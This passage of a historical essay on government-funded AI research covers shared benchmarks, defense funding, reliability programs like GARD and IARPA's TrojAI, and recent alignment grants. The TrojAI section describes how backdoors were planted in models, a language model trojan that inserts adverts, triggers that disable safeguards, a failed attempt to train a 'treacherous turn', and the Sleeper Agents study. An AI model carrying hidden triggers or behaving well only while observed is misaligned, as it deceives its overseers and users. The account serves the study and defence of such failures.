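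Without tests, researchers could also abandon problems that they had not solved. Church and Hestness recall that in the 1980s each funding proposal promised more than the last, and that researchers declared the old problems solved when the money ran out. In 1988, Kenneth Church published a program that labeled words as nouns, verbs and so on. People had told him that this problem was already solved, along with the rest of grammar. He was frightened to present such a modest result at a conference, but the audience was pleased to see something that worked.

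The interviews probably understate the harm the tests did. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications in the field, most of whom worked in North America. Someone who lost funding for an unfashionable idea in 1995 and left the field would not be in the sample.

### How one method took over

Koch and Peterson make the larger claim that shared tests prepared artificial intelligence research for the dominance of a single method. They interviewed 45 people and used archives and publication data. Until the 1980s, they argue, rival schools could not agree on what made a theory good. Some wanted programs that reasoned like people, while others wanted formal logic or an imitation of the brain. Test scores let the field progress without settling this disagreement, because any method that predicted the right answers was worth considering.

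The same score did not measure other virtues, such as learning from little data or being easy to explain. Once larger neural networks reliably scored higher, the safest way to publish was to slightly improve the best existing network. Large companies owned most of the data and computers this required, so they gained influence over what everyone else studied. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture", by analogy with farms that grow a single crop.

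To check this, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 conferences, published from 1993 to 2018, for terms associated with five approaches. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while those on the other four stayed roughly level. Gururaja and colleagues found a similar concentration in language research, where 46.7 percent of the papers in the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) archive in 2021 cited a single model, Google's BERT.

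But Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that testing alone does not produce a monoculture. For 25 years after the first DARPA speech test, several families of methods coexisted, and their popularity shifted. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular first, then support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. None could greatly outperform the others with the computers and data of the time. Reviewers also still asked for theory and for graphs showing how much data a method needed.

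The narrowing began when one method could turn extra computing power into higher scores and companies were willing to pay for that power. Shared tests then probably sped it up by letting everyone see quickly which method to copy, but they can't be the reason it began in 2013 rather than 1993.

The publication counts are also limited evidence. The number of papers on the other approaches stayed level, so their share of a growing field fell, but this doesn't show that researchers abandoned them. The data start six years after DARPA's first test, so they can't show how varied the field was before testing began, and there is no comparison with a field that had no tests. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint with a very similar argument, instead describes a "symbiosis" between the tests and large networks. The tests rewarded accuracy, which large networks were good at, and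 because the networks were so hard to understand, reviewers had little besides the score to judge them by.

Language research had already narrowed once, under more direct influence from DARPA. Church and Liberman recall that very few papers at ACL conferences were statistical in 1990 and almost all were ten years later. DARPA's tests encouraged that shift, though they were not its only cause.

### What a single score leaves out

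Church had helped bring statistics back into the field, but he came to think that his side had won too completely. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he writes that he and his colleagues had only wanted "a seat at the table", but statistical methods now left hardly any room for anything else. None of the three standard textbooks he checked mentioned John Pierce, whose criticisms had done much to end funding in the 1960s. Students were graduating with a deep knowledge of statistical translation but little idea of what linguists had learned about grammar or the sounds of speech.

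One of his examples comes from AT&T, which had a collection of comments by its telephone operators that annotators had marked as good or bad for the company. An insult such as "Mickey Mouse" was good for AT&T if it described a competitor and bad if it described AT&T itself. Many systems of the time gave each word a fixed weight and combined the weights, so they couldn't handle a word whose effect reversed depending on what it described. Researchers tended to leave such words out, even though these words expressed the strongest opinions.

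Church expected the easy gains to run out and the field to return to linguistics in the 2010s, but he and Hestness later conceded that this forecast was wrong. Neural networks instead learned many such dependencies from examples. Neglecting linguistics therefore seems to have harmed the systems less than he feared. It may have done more harm to evaluation, where linguists are still useful. Linguists were needed, for instance, to write the trick sentences that recently showed how often good translation models overlook errors.

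His warnings about scores have held up better. Church and Hestness point out that published rankings rarely show which differences are large enough to matter. A score can also hide the kind of mistake a system makes. When people label parts of speech, their labels differ from each other about as often as a good program's labels differ from theirs, which makes the program look as good as a person. But the program makes some mistakes that no person would make, and these count the same in the score as reasonable differences of opinion. Church believes this held back work on the problem for decades.

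They also describe "Godfrey's gap", named after their colleague Jack Godfrey, who noticed that systems did much worse on sponsors' real tasks than on academic tests. One cause is that researchers usually take training and test data from the same source. The Kinyarwanda translation system that did well on religious text but badly on disaster reports is an extreme case. Surprise languages were partly an attempt to close this gap, so a funder can correct some of a test's faults by designing a harder one.

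Church and Hestness worry about "mindless metrics" but think the "content-free debates" of earlier years were worse, because reviewers favored papers from their own school and personalities counted for more than facts. Many of Gururaja's interviewees thought shared tests were necessary, and nearly all thought them increasingly insufficient. One complained that the immediate goal of a typical paper is "to get another 2%". In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) accuse computational linguists of a growing "obsession" with tables of numbers.

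### Military aims in calls for basic research

A researcher can object to defense funding even if it produces excellent science. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that the Defense Department draws academics into military work by calling it basic research. They found 46,175 funding calls on a government website, narrowed these to the department's 9,292, and kept the 7,187 that were PDF documents. The calls date from 2007 to 2023. They used software to help find groups of related calls, and they read a selection closely. They describe the results as indicative, so the collection should not be treated as a statistical sample.

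Widder and colleagues' clearest example is the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship. It defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind, then requires the work to be "related to long-term national security needs". An Army call for historically Black colleges suggests that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that applicants learn to think about their work in military terms to win funding, while the word "basic" lets them feel they have nothing to do with weapons.

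They also identify a pattern they call "one small problem". An official praises a method's success and then names a defect that makes it unsuitable for the military, and that defect becomes the reason for the next grant. The defect named in one 2011 call is that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" rather than average people.

The department and researchers influence each other, which Widder and colleagues call "mutual enlistment". Soon after techniques became fashionable in universities, officials took them up. When officials revised the call for one program on the social sciences, they changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of a popular algorithm. To that extent, the department followed researchers rather than steering them.

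A funding call shows what officials wanted, or thought they had to write, but not what anyone did with the money, and the two can differ greatly. Koch and Peterson quote Feigenbaum's recollection that his group explained the military value of its work so poorly that ARPA's staff wrote the explanations themselves and attached them to the proposals. The researchers never saw this text, which evidently had little effect on their work, so they did not know how the agency was justifying that work.

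The charge of disguise fits DARPA's language programs less well. Wayne spoke openly about soldiers and intelligence linguists, and GALE's call for proposals named analysts in its goal. A professor who joined GALE almost certainly knew that the work had a military use.

That work also has unusually extensive civilian uses. Google's translation service grew partly out of DARPA-funded research, and Facebook trained a speech model on IARPA's telephone calls. The same Arabic software can help an officer choose which intercepted documents to read and help a refugee understand a letter from a landlord. These benefits count heavily in judging whether the public got something for its money. They do not remove the objection of someone who refuses on principle to help an army, since the officer still has the software. Research on aiming artillery would have much smaller civilian benefits.

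Refusing defense funding is also harder in some places than others. Widder and colleagues note that the department supplies 42 percent of research funding at Carnegie Mellon, where Gururaja works. He discloses that military money partly supports his research, though not this study, so in his case, at least, the funding did not prevent the criticism.

### Taking part without a contract

Shared tests were much more open than the earlier long-term funding had been. A group no longer needed to know the right people, so a French laboratory without a DARPA contract could come first in the 1993 dictation test. Church and Hestness, citing Mark Liberman, report that taking part became so valuable that many groups joined without funding.

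The field later became less open, despite open data. Gururaja's interviewees said that shared software had cut the time a new student needs to get started from six months to a few weeks. But they said reviewers now expect university researchers to match results from companies with far more computing power. One recalled that in the past everybody knew Google's system was better because it used the whole internet, and nobody demanded that a university match it. Another feared the growth of "an upper class of AI".

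The openness also depended on what the agencies chose to release, and when, as the long wait for LORELEI's Uyghur data showed.

### Testing without defense money

Other fields adopted shared tests with little or no help from defense agencies, so we can separate some effects of the testing from those of the money. Researchers on document search used shared tests decades before TREC. In machine learning, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of data sets online, and ranking methods by their scores on such data became standard practice. Netflix and Yelp later paid for contests.

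Researchers in these fields also came to chase small gains, and those who worked on images turned to neural networks at least as completely as those who worked on language. Testing by any funder therefore leads to these habits, especially when conferences reward high scores. It also leads to the same openness if the funder releases the data. DARPA mainly made shared tests spread faster and more widely. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits the agency with the authority and resources to make them the norm. Language researchers would probably have adopted them without DARPA, but some years later.

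Researchers' caution about risky ideas depends on how a funder uses the scores. A civilian agency that canceled contracts after one bad year would discourage long projects as much as a defense agency that did the same. A defense agency can use the tests to track progress while still funding a few methods that score lower.

Defense money did not always favor the dominant method. Widder and colleagues found that around 2017 and 2018, some Defense Department funding calls cited the "crippling fragility" of neural networks, and several barred applicants from using them. Officials were wary because small changes in conditions could make a network fail. By about 2020, they had largely accepted neural networks, which everyone else was using.

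The effects specific to defense funding have more to do with what the tests covered. A civilian funder would have had little reason to spend years on translating Arabic broadcasts into English while neglecting translation from English into Arabic. It also would not have raised the same moral objections, or put the research at risk when Congress closed an office over a surveillance project.

Secrecy probably also made Godfrey's gap worse. An intelligence agency usually can't share the calls it intercepts, so its contractors practice on substitutes and may never learn how well their systems work on the real ones. By contrast, a hospital that wants better dictation software can let researchers study real recordings, if patients consent, and report where the software fails.

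## 2016 to 2026: Defense and intelligence programs on AI reliability

While LORELEI and MATERIAL were still running, DARPA and IARPA began funding research on whether people can rely on AI systems. They organized it like the language programs, with program managers, competing contractors and, in one case, blind tests at NIST. Four of the new programs were close to alignment research. Explainable AI funded work on systems that give reasons for their answers, and Assured Autonomy funded work on keeping vehicles safe when their software learns. GARD dealt with inputs that an enemy has altered to fool a model, and TrojAI with harmful behavior that someone has hidden in a model during training.

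Officers mostly fear that a system will break, that an enemy will tamper with it, or that its users will misjudge it. Alignment researchers share these worries, but they also worry that a system could learn the wrong goals in ordinary training, without any tampering.

### Explanations for analysts and operators

DARPA planned Explainable AI in 2015 and funded the research for four years from 2017, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). David Gunning, the program manager, set bidders two challenge problems, data analysis and autonomy, in his slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). AFCEA, an association for military communications, describes the intended uses as supporting an analyst and recording what unmanned systems do. In a program update, Gunning (2017) lists what users want to know, including why the system did not do something else, when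 it fails, and how to correct an error.

The program was broader than most machine learning research because it included psychology. Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a useful explanation needs an explainable model, an interface that presents the explanation, and some knowledge of what people need from it. The aim was for users to trust a system "appropriately", which includes distrusting it when it is likely to be wrong.

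That aim suits an analyst better than a researcher looking for hidden, misaligned goals. An analyst who learns that a system does badly on blurred images can use it more sensibly, even if the explanation leaves out most of what the model computed. The researcher needs to know what the model computed, because the model could produce a reassuring explanation for a harmful action.

### Assured Autonomy and GARD

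According to DARPA's briefing for Assured Autonomy bidders, engineers can vouch for the safety of electronic car brakes that a driver operates, but not of brakes that a neural network applies to avoid a collision, particularly if the controller keeps learning. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page explains that existing methods assume a system stops changing once it is in use. The program therefore combined mathematical checks at the design stage with software that monitors the system while it runs.

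One team brought together Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, its work included proofs about the learned parts of a vehicle and monitors to catch unsafe behavior on the road. DARPA took its test problems from military vehicles but wanted the contractors to produce public tools that commercial firms could also use.

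These methods need a precise statement of what counts as safe. For a braking car, an engineer can specify a minimum distance to the obstacle. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether an assistant is honest and does what its user meant, so the program's methods transfer to alignment only where researchers can state the requirement exactly.

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program began in 2019. DARPA (2019) justified it by citing an experiment in which researchers altered a stop sign so that a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defenses protected against particular attacks, and DARPA wanted ones that covered many kinds. Intel (2020) announced that it would lead one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, in a four-year effort it described only as "multimillion-dollar". ExecutiveGov also lists researchers from IBM, Google, the University of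 Chicago, Two Six Technologies and the nonprofit MITRE.

The program's test bed, Armory, let researchers run a defense against known attacks and then vary the conditions to see whether it still worked. Armory used a software library that others had developed and GARD later improved, as DARPA (2021) acknowledges. As the program wound down in 2024, DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Even the best available defense may still be inadequate, and tests against known attacks are weak evidence of how well it would handle new ones.

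GARD also probably created little new interest. DARPA's *GARD* page describes research on such attacks as a "rapidly proliferating field". Google had its own reasons to protect its models, though Turek told ClearanceJobs (2024) that some of the new algorithms came from joint work with Google's researchers. The shared tools probably made more difference than the extra people.

### TrojAI and the hidden trigger

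A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. A model might read road signs correctly for months and then misread any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing will not reveal this unless a tester happens to use that sticker.

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started the research the next year. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation the program was meant for, in which an agency buys or downloads a finished model, cannot inspect the training data, and has to decide whether to use it. Four teams worked on the problem, led by Arm, SRI International, Peraton and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). IARPA extended the program in 2022 to cover more kinds of models and the removal of trojans.

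NIST and its partners had to produce the models as well as the tests. They made 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. In the simplest case, they added a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and changed those images' labels, so that the model learned its normal task but mislabeled images containing the pattern. Later triggers included photo filters, phrases, and patterns of obstacles in a maze. One language model answered the user's question correctly and then went on to advertise an invented product, often one it had not seen in training.

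The testers had to make sure that detectors were finding trojans and not just inaccurate models. A poorly trained sign-reading model also confuses signs, so they kept only models that were accurate on normal inputs. They trained each model from scratch where feasible, because a trojan is much easier to find in an altered copy of a public model, which a detector can compare with the original.

Teams in TrojAI got one set of models to learn from, and NIST kept two other sets secret. Unlike the speech groups of the 1980s, they had to send their software to NIST, which ran it on machines cut off from the internet. They could submit software roughly every 12 hours. NIST used the second secret set to check whether a team had merely adjusted its detector to the first through repeated attempts.

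### What the scores rewarded

A detector had to give the probability that a model contained a trojan. NIST at first ranked the detectors by cross-entropy, where lower is better:

**Cross-entropy = average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer)**

A detector that answers 0.5 every time gets a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, where lower is better. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the pass mark for that round as 0.3465, half the loss from guessing. A detector would reach it by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71 percent each time.

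The formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A detector that assigns a clean model a 99.9 percent chance of being poisoned gets a penalty of 6.9, while one that assigns 90 percent gets 2.3, although a buyer would reject the model either way. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. Over more than a dozen submissions, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 but hardly got better at telling poisoned models from clean ones.

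NIST later made ROC-AUC the main score. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In a December 2022 test on 120 models that screen PDF files for malware, cross-entropy and ROC-AUC ranked different submissions first. One team's detector, which output only 0 or 0.92, had the best cross-entropy, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. If half the models were poisoned, these figures fit a detector that caught all 60 of them and wrongly flagged 5 of the 60 clean ones. Another submission had the best ROC-AUC, 0.992, but a much worse cross-entropy of 0.244. A detail of the scoring had determined what researchers spent their time on, as the penalty for wrong answers had in the air travel tests.

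### Two ways to find a trojan

The teams converged on two methods. In *weight analysis*, a program computes statistics on the numbers that make up a model and learns from examples how poisoned models differ from clean ones. ICSI's version took only about ten minutes to check all the models in the PDF test. In *trigger inversion*, a program searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces the same wrong answer. This takes far more computing, but it remained more effective as models grew. The table gives ROC-AUC scores from the final report.

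| Models tested | Weight analysis (ICSI) | Trigger inversion (best listed team) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, March 2021 | | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Crossing a simple maze, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Spotting Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
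| Large language models, April 2024 | | 1.00 |

The scores do not form a trend, because each round had new models and often a new task. Teams repeatedly reached a high score, and the testers then moved on to something harder. Late in the program, teams scored low on network traffic, which shows that experience with earlier rounds did not always help.

Detectors often failed outside the test they were built for. NIST took the detectors from three image rounds and ran each on the other rounds' models. The Arm team's detector, submitted for the December 2020 round, did well on that round's models but badly on those from the rounds before and after. Perspecta, working with Purdue and Rutgers universities, got better each round at building detectors that also worked on earlier models. NIST warns on its *Results* page that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

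IARPA benefited from funding several approaches at once instead of keeping only the winner after each round. When the testers combined the best detector from each team, they got a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in ten of the first eleven rounds. In one round, cross-entropy fell by nearly half, from 0.252 to 0.134.

The gap between academic tests and real tasks is harder to measure for trojan detection than it was for speech. Researchers tried TrojAI's methods on models in public repositories and found no coordinated attack, so the testers had invented every trojan in the tests. An intelligence agency could at least check a translation system against documents it had already translated.

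### Large language models

Only 194 of the tested models were large language models, because Meta released the first suitable ones in 2023, late in the program. Four teams had perfect scores in the April 2024 round.

Purdue's winning method, BAIT, exploits how such a model learns a fixed response. If a trojan makes the model output a particular sentence, the model tends to follow each word of that sentence with the next, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each word in the model's vocabulary in turn to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model then continues with unusual certainty. It can find the hidden sentence this way without finding the trigger.

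But the secret test contained just 12 models, and every trojan in it had a fixed trigger and a fixed response that worked more than 95 percent of the time. The testers later tried the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 other models whose trojans worked less often. Their results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. An attacker might be satisfied with an unreliable trojan if thousands of people use the model.

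Other trojans have no fixed wording to search for. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the testing organizations, showed that a topic such as computer science could trigger a trojan, and that the trojan could disable the model's safeguards. This helps explain why, despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The largest models in the tests had nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The program did not get to the largest commercial models, reasoning models, or agents that act on their own.

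Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. NIST scored this with a measure called fidelity:

**Fidelity = share of the trojan's success removed × share of normal ability kept**

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and the model keeps 90 percent of its ability, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Even with a high score, a buyer cannot be sure that the trojan is gone. SRI's best method for image models scored above 0.9. For language models, the best score on the December 2024 leaderboard was 0.52, not much above the 0.45 of NIST's own sample program.

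### Faults that nobody planted

Some of TrojAI's most relevant results for alignment came from side projects. The testers found that clean models often have "natural trojans", shortcuts learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these almost as if someone had planted them. They were a nuisance in the tests because they caused detectors to flag clean models, but a method that finds them is useful for safety even when there is no attacker.

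The evaluation team also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues its own aims once they cannot. They trained agents in simple simulated worlds with a signal representing an observer, and set the rewards to favor such a turn. None of the agents learned to do it, though the team could easily train the behavior into them directly, as it did with other trojans. This result is weak evidence about today's language models, which know far more about people and oversight than an agent in a toy world does.

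In another experiment, researchers recorded the internal activity of each of 40 language models when a trojan was active and when it was not, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new inputs. This detector, called a linear probe, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 if the model had learned to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 if the response could come at any later point. The signal was usually clear after the first four of the model's 32 layers. However, the researchers needed examples of the active trojan to build the probe, so they had to know the trigger already.

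They also tried to turn recovered triggers into pictures that people could recognize, a goal similar to that of Explainable AI. In an outside competition, 100 people chose from eight possible descriptions of each picture. Ninety-two percent recognized a clownfish, but only 3 percent recognized an apple, well below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. A user may therefore have a correct detector and still not know what the model has learned.

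### Who took part

IARPA opened TrojAI's tests to everyone and published the training models, some of which remain available through NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. But Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped for more outside participation. TrojAI had no outside success like the French laboratory's in the 1993 dictation test, perhaps partly because entrants had to package research software to run unattended on a government server.

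Researchers could also study hidden behavior through the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate public competition. It included a track for building trojans that are harder to detect, which TrojAI did not pay its contractors to do. Purdue's team later used test sentences from the competition's 2023 edition.

The hidden-trigger experiment most relevant to alignment also came from outside the program. In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers led by the AI company Anthropic trained models to be helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior and sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger better. The planted trigger was a stand-in for deception that a model develops on its own. TrojAI largely left out that possibility because it focused on buyers and attackers.

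TrojAI very likely increased work on trojan detection. Research on backdoors was at an early stage in 2019, and few companies would have made thousands of poisoned models for their competitors to study. The program is less likely to have created the interest in trojans, since researchers had already published the basic attack and one of the main defenses. By the time its teams turned to language models, AI companies had strong reasons of their own to look for hidden behavior.

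DARPA's later assurance work has drawn partly on the same contractors. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* describes an effort to combine neural networks with explicit, rule-based reasoning, which should make a system's correctness easier to check. The groups developing evidence of correctness include SRI, which worked on TrojAI, and Rockwell Collins, whose successor Collins Aerospace worked on Assured Autonomy. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which also helped test TrojAI, is to evaluate the results and demonstrate their value for Defense Department missions.

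## 2023 to 2026: Governments fund alignment research directly

The defense programs touched on alignment through work on enemy attacks and unreliable equipment. From 2023, governments also funded research on AI systems that go wrong without an attacker, and much of the money came from civilian agencies. Most of the grants are too recent to have produced results, so the evidence is mainly about what officials asked for and whom they chose to fund.

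### The National Science Foundation's first call

In February 2023 NSF offered $20 million for AI safety research. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on a website for alignment researchers, reports that the offer followed a year of negotiation and that support from the foundation Open Philanthropy was essential. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the program.

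NSF's call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited research on withstanding rare events, monitoring systems for unexpected behavior, and inspecting a model's internal logic. One failure NSF hoped to prevent was "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, under which conditions it would hold, and how they would check it. NSF excluded research on defending against attackers. It also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate, so researchers could not relabel their ordinary work as safety research.

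In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, most of them about robots, vehicles, power grids and similar systems. A Princeton team planned software that watches a robot and steps in when the robot is about to act unsafely. A team at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software might fail. Only two of NSF's project summaries, from Harvard and from a team at UCLA and Illinois, are mainly about AI that generates text or other content. None of the 11 summaries mentions inspecting the internal logic of a large model, although NSF had invited such work in its call for proposals.

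The likely reason is that engineers who work on robots and control systems were already used to stating safety requirements and proving that a system meets them. The contractors in the 2003 surprise language exercise had also mostly built the kinds of systems they were already working on. NSF's money probably did more to expand research on safe autonomous machines than to move people toward language models, though most of the negotiation took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

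### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. AISI asked researchers how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to block those actions when systems do attempt them. AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups topics by academic discipline so that a mathematician or an economist can find the relevant problems. Applicants could also propose other topics, and AISI referred them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research for ideas.

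AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the selection process. Applicants first described the problem and their solution in at most 500 words. AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted teams then spent four weeks improving their plans with an AISI "research sponsor". A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final versions, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria.

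According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60 projects in eight countries. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

The announcement describes three of the projects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

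The economists and the Stanford team are applying expertise from other areas to alignment, as AISI hoped. It will take years to find out whether they stay in the field. Most of the prolific speech researchers who entered computational linguistics during DARPA's tests later left.

The Stanford project shows how hard it is to separate safety from performance. Its researchers will also check whether changing one part of the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Under NSF's rules, they would have had to show that safety was more than a by-product.

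Some funders are companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project. Their involvement makes it more likely that someone will use the results, but it also gives them some influence over which ideas receive public money. Bengio, whose nonprofit won a grant, sits on the advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, as they were among ARPA's favored grantees decades ago.

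In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer. AISI now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty is a reason not to move a laboratory into a new field, since a doctoral student needs several years of funding.

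AISI also runs smaller programs. Its *Grants* page lists 20 projects on risks to society as a whole and a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project. AISI asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right criterion, but applicants have an obvious reason to say they meet it.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency modeled on DARPA, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a program that began in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. The program originally aimed to develop a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act in a setting such as a power grid only with mathematical evidence that the risk of harm was acceptably low. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to require gatekeepers for powerful AI.

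ARIA (2025) planned to give £18 million to one organization for the machine learning part of the work. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. It canceled the competition in 2025, close to the deadline for those proposals.

David Dalrymple, the program's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every team. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" when Dalrymple mentioned this to colleagues.

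Few funders apply the counterfactual test to their own programs so bluntly. ARIA could change course quickly because a director had wide authority and no peer review panel had to agree. The decision also shows that the case for a government program can weaken quickly when companies are working on the same problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann has since cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program that would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The result supports Dalrymple's forecast, at least for programming.

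Nora Ammann, who became program director, gave another reason for changing the plan in May 2026. She said timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement.

Unlike a normal software test, which covers only the cases someone tries, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. A small, trusted program can check the proof, so whether the AI that wrote it is trustworthy does not matter much, as long as people have stated the requirement correctly. Dalrymple's example is a verified firewall for connections between power stations or water systems. DARPA's HACMS program had shown that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter, but writing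 the proofs took too much work for large systems. ARIA expects AI to do most of that work.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build verified security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break each system. The work could protect infrastructure from human hackers and AI systems, but it would not make those AI systems better aligned. Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, so the program's success now partly depends on alignment research done elsewhere.

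### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness with NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Breaking Defense, the plan proposed this work because developers often cannot explain a model's output, which makes the model hard to use where lives are at stake. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the program but wanted it to include topics that companies neglect, such as interactions among many AI agents.

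The resulting program, AI Forge, brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies in January 2026 to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 of these problems. For interpretability, DARPA wants ways to trace a failure back through a long series of actions, even when nobody can look inside the model. For control, it wants models that detect when a task is beyond their ability and request human help, and secure test environments that assume the AI inside may be untrustworthy. The robustness problems include poisoned training data and groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members, which covers part of what O'Brien asked for.

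These topics are much closer to alignment than TrojAI's were. DARPA explicitly includes two problems that can arise without an adversary: training objectives that do not capture what people want, and goals that a model learns correctly in training but applies wrongly elsewhere.

DARPA argues that the problems are "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for an agent that must keep secrets while moving between classified networks, but less so for interpretability or for containing agents that write code, because companies need both for their own products. Eight companies helped draw up the list, which also suggests some commercial interest.

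NSF and DARPA invited universities to describe their capabilities by June 22, 2026, and DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses. Selected teams present their ideas at a pitch day, and a governing council picks the winners. According to GovSignals, which hosts the program's website, each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council. DARPA has not yet published a total budget or a list of winners.

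DARPA plans to revise the topics every six months. For the second cycle, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine questions instead of 15 problems, and a fourth area on deciding whether a system should still be trusted as conditions change. Frequent revision makes sense because AI is changing quickly, but a student who starts a five-year doctorate on one of these topics could see the list change ten times, which fits badly with DARPA's aim of building a "durable research ecosystem". GALE's teams, by contrast, knew their languages and final accuracy target up to five years ahead.

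Besides AI Forge, DARPA has another new program in this area called CLARA. It combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning, and proposals were due in April 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

### NIST's new tests

In July 2026 NIST launched a platform called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). It revives much of the common task method, including the hidden data and the neutral scorer. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, in which a model receives text and an image and answers in text.

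| Task | Test items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function adds up misses and false alarms, with a weight for each, much as the scores for Babel and MATERIAL did.

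Participants can submit a model or supply a task with data that nobody else can access. NIST (2026) plans to publish scores under each model's name and eventually to offer hundreds of tests, including some with sensitive government data. At launch it had results for only one model. Keeping the data secret matters more than it did in the 1980s, because companies train models on much of the public web and may accidentally include a published test.

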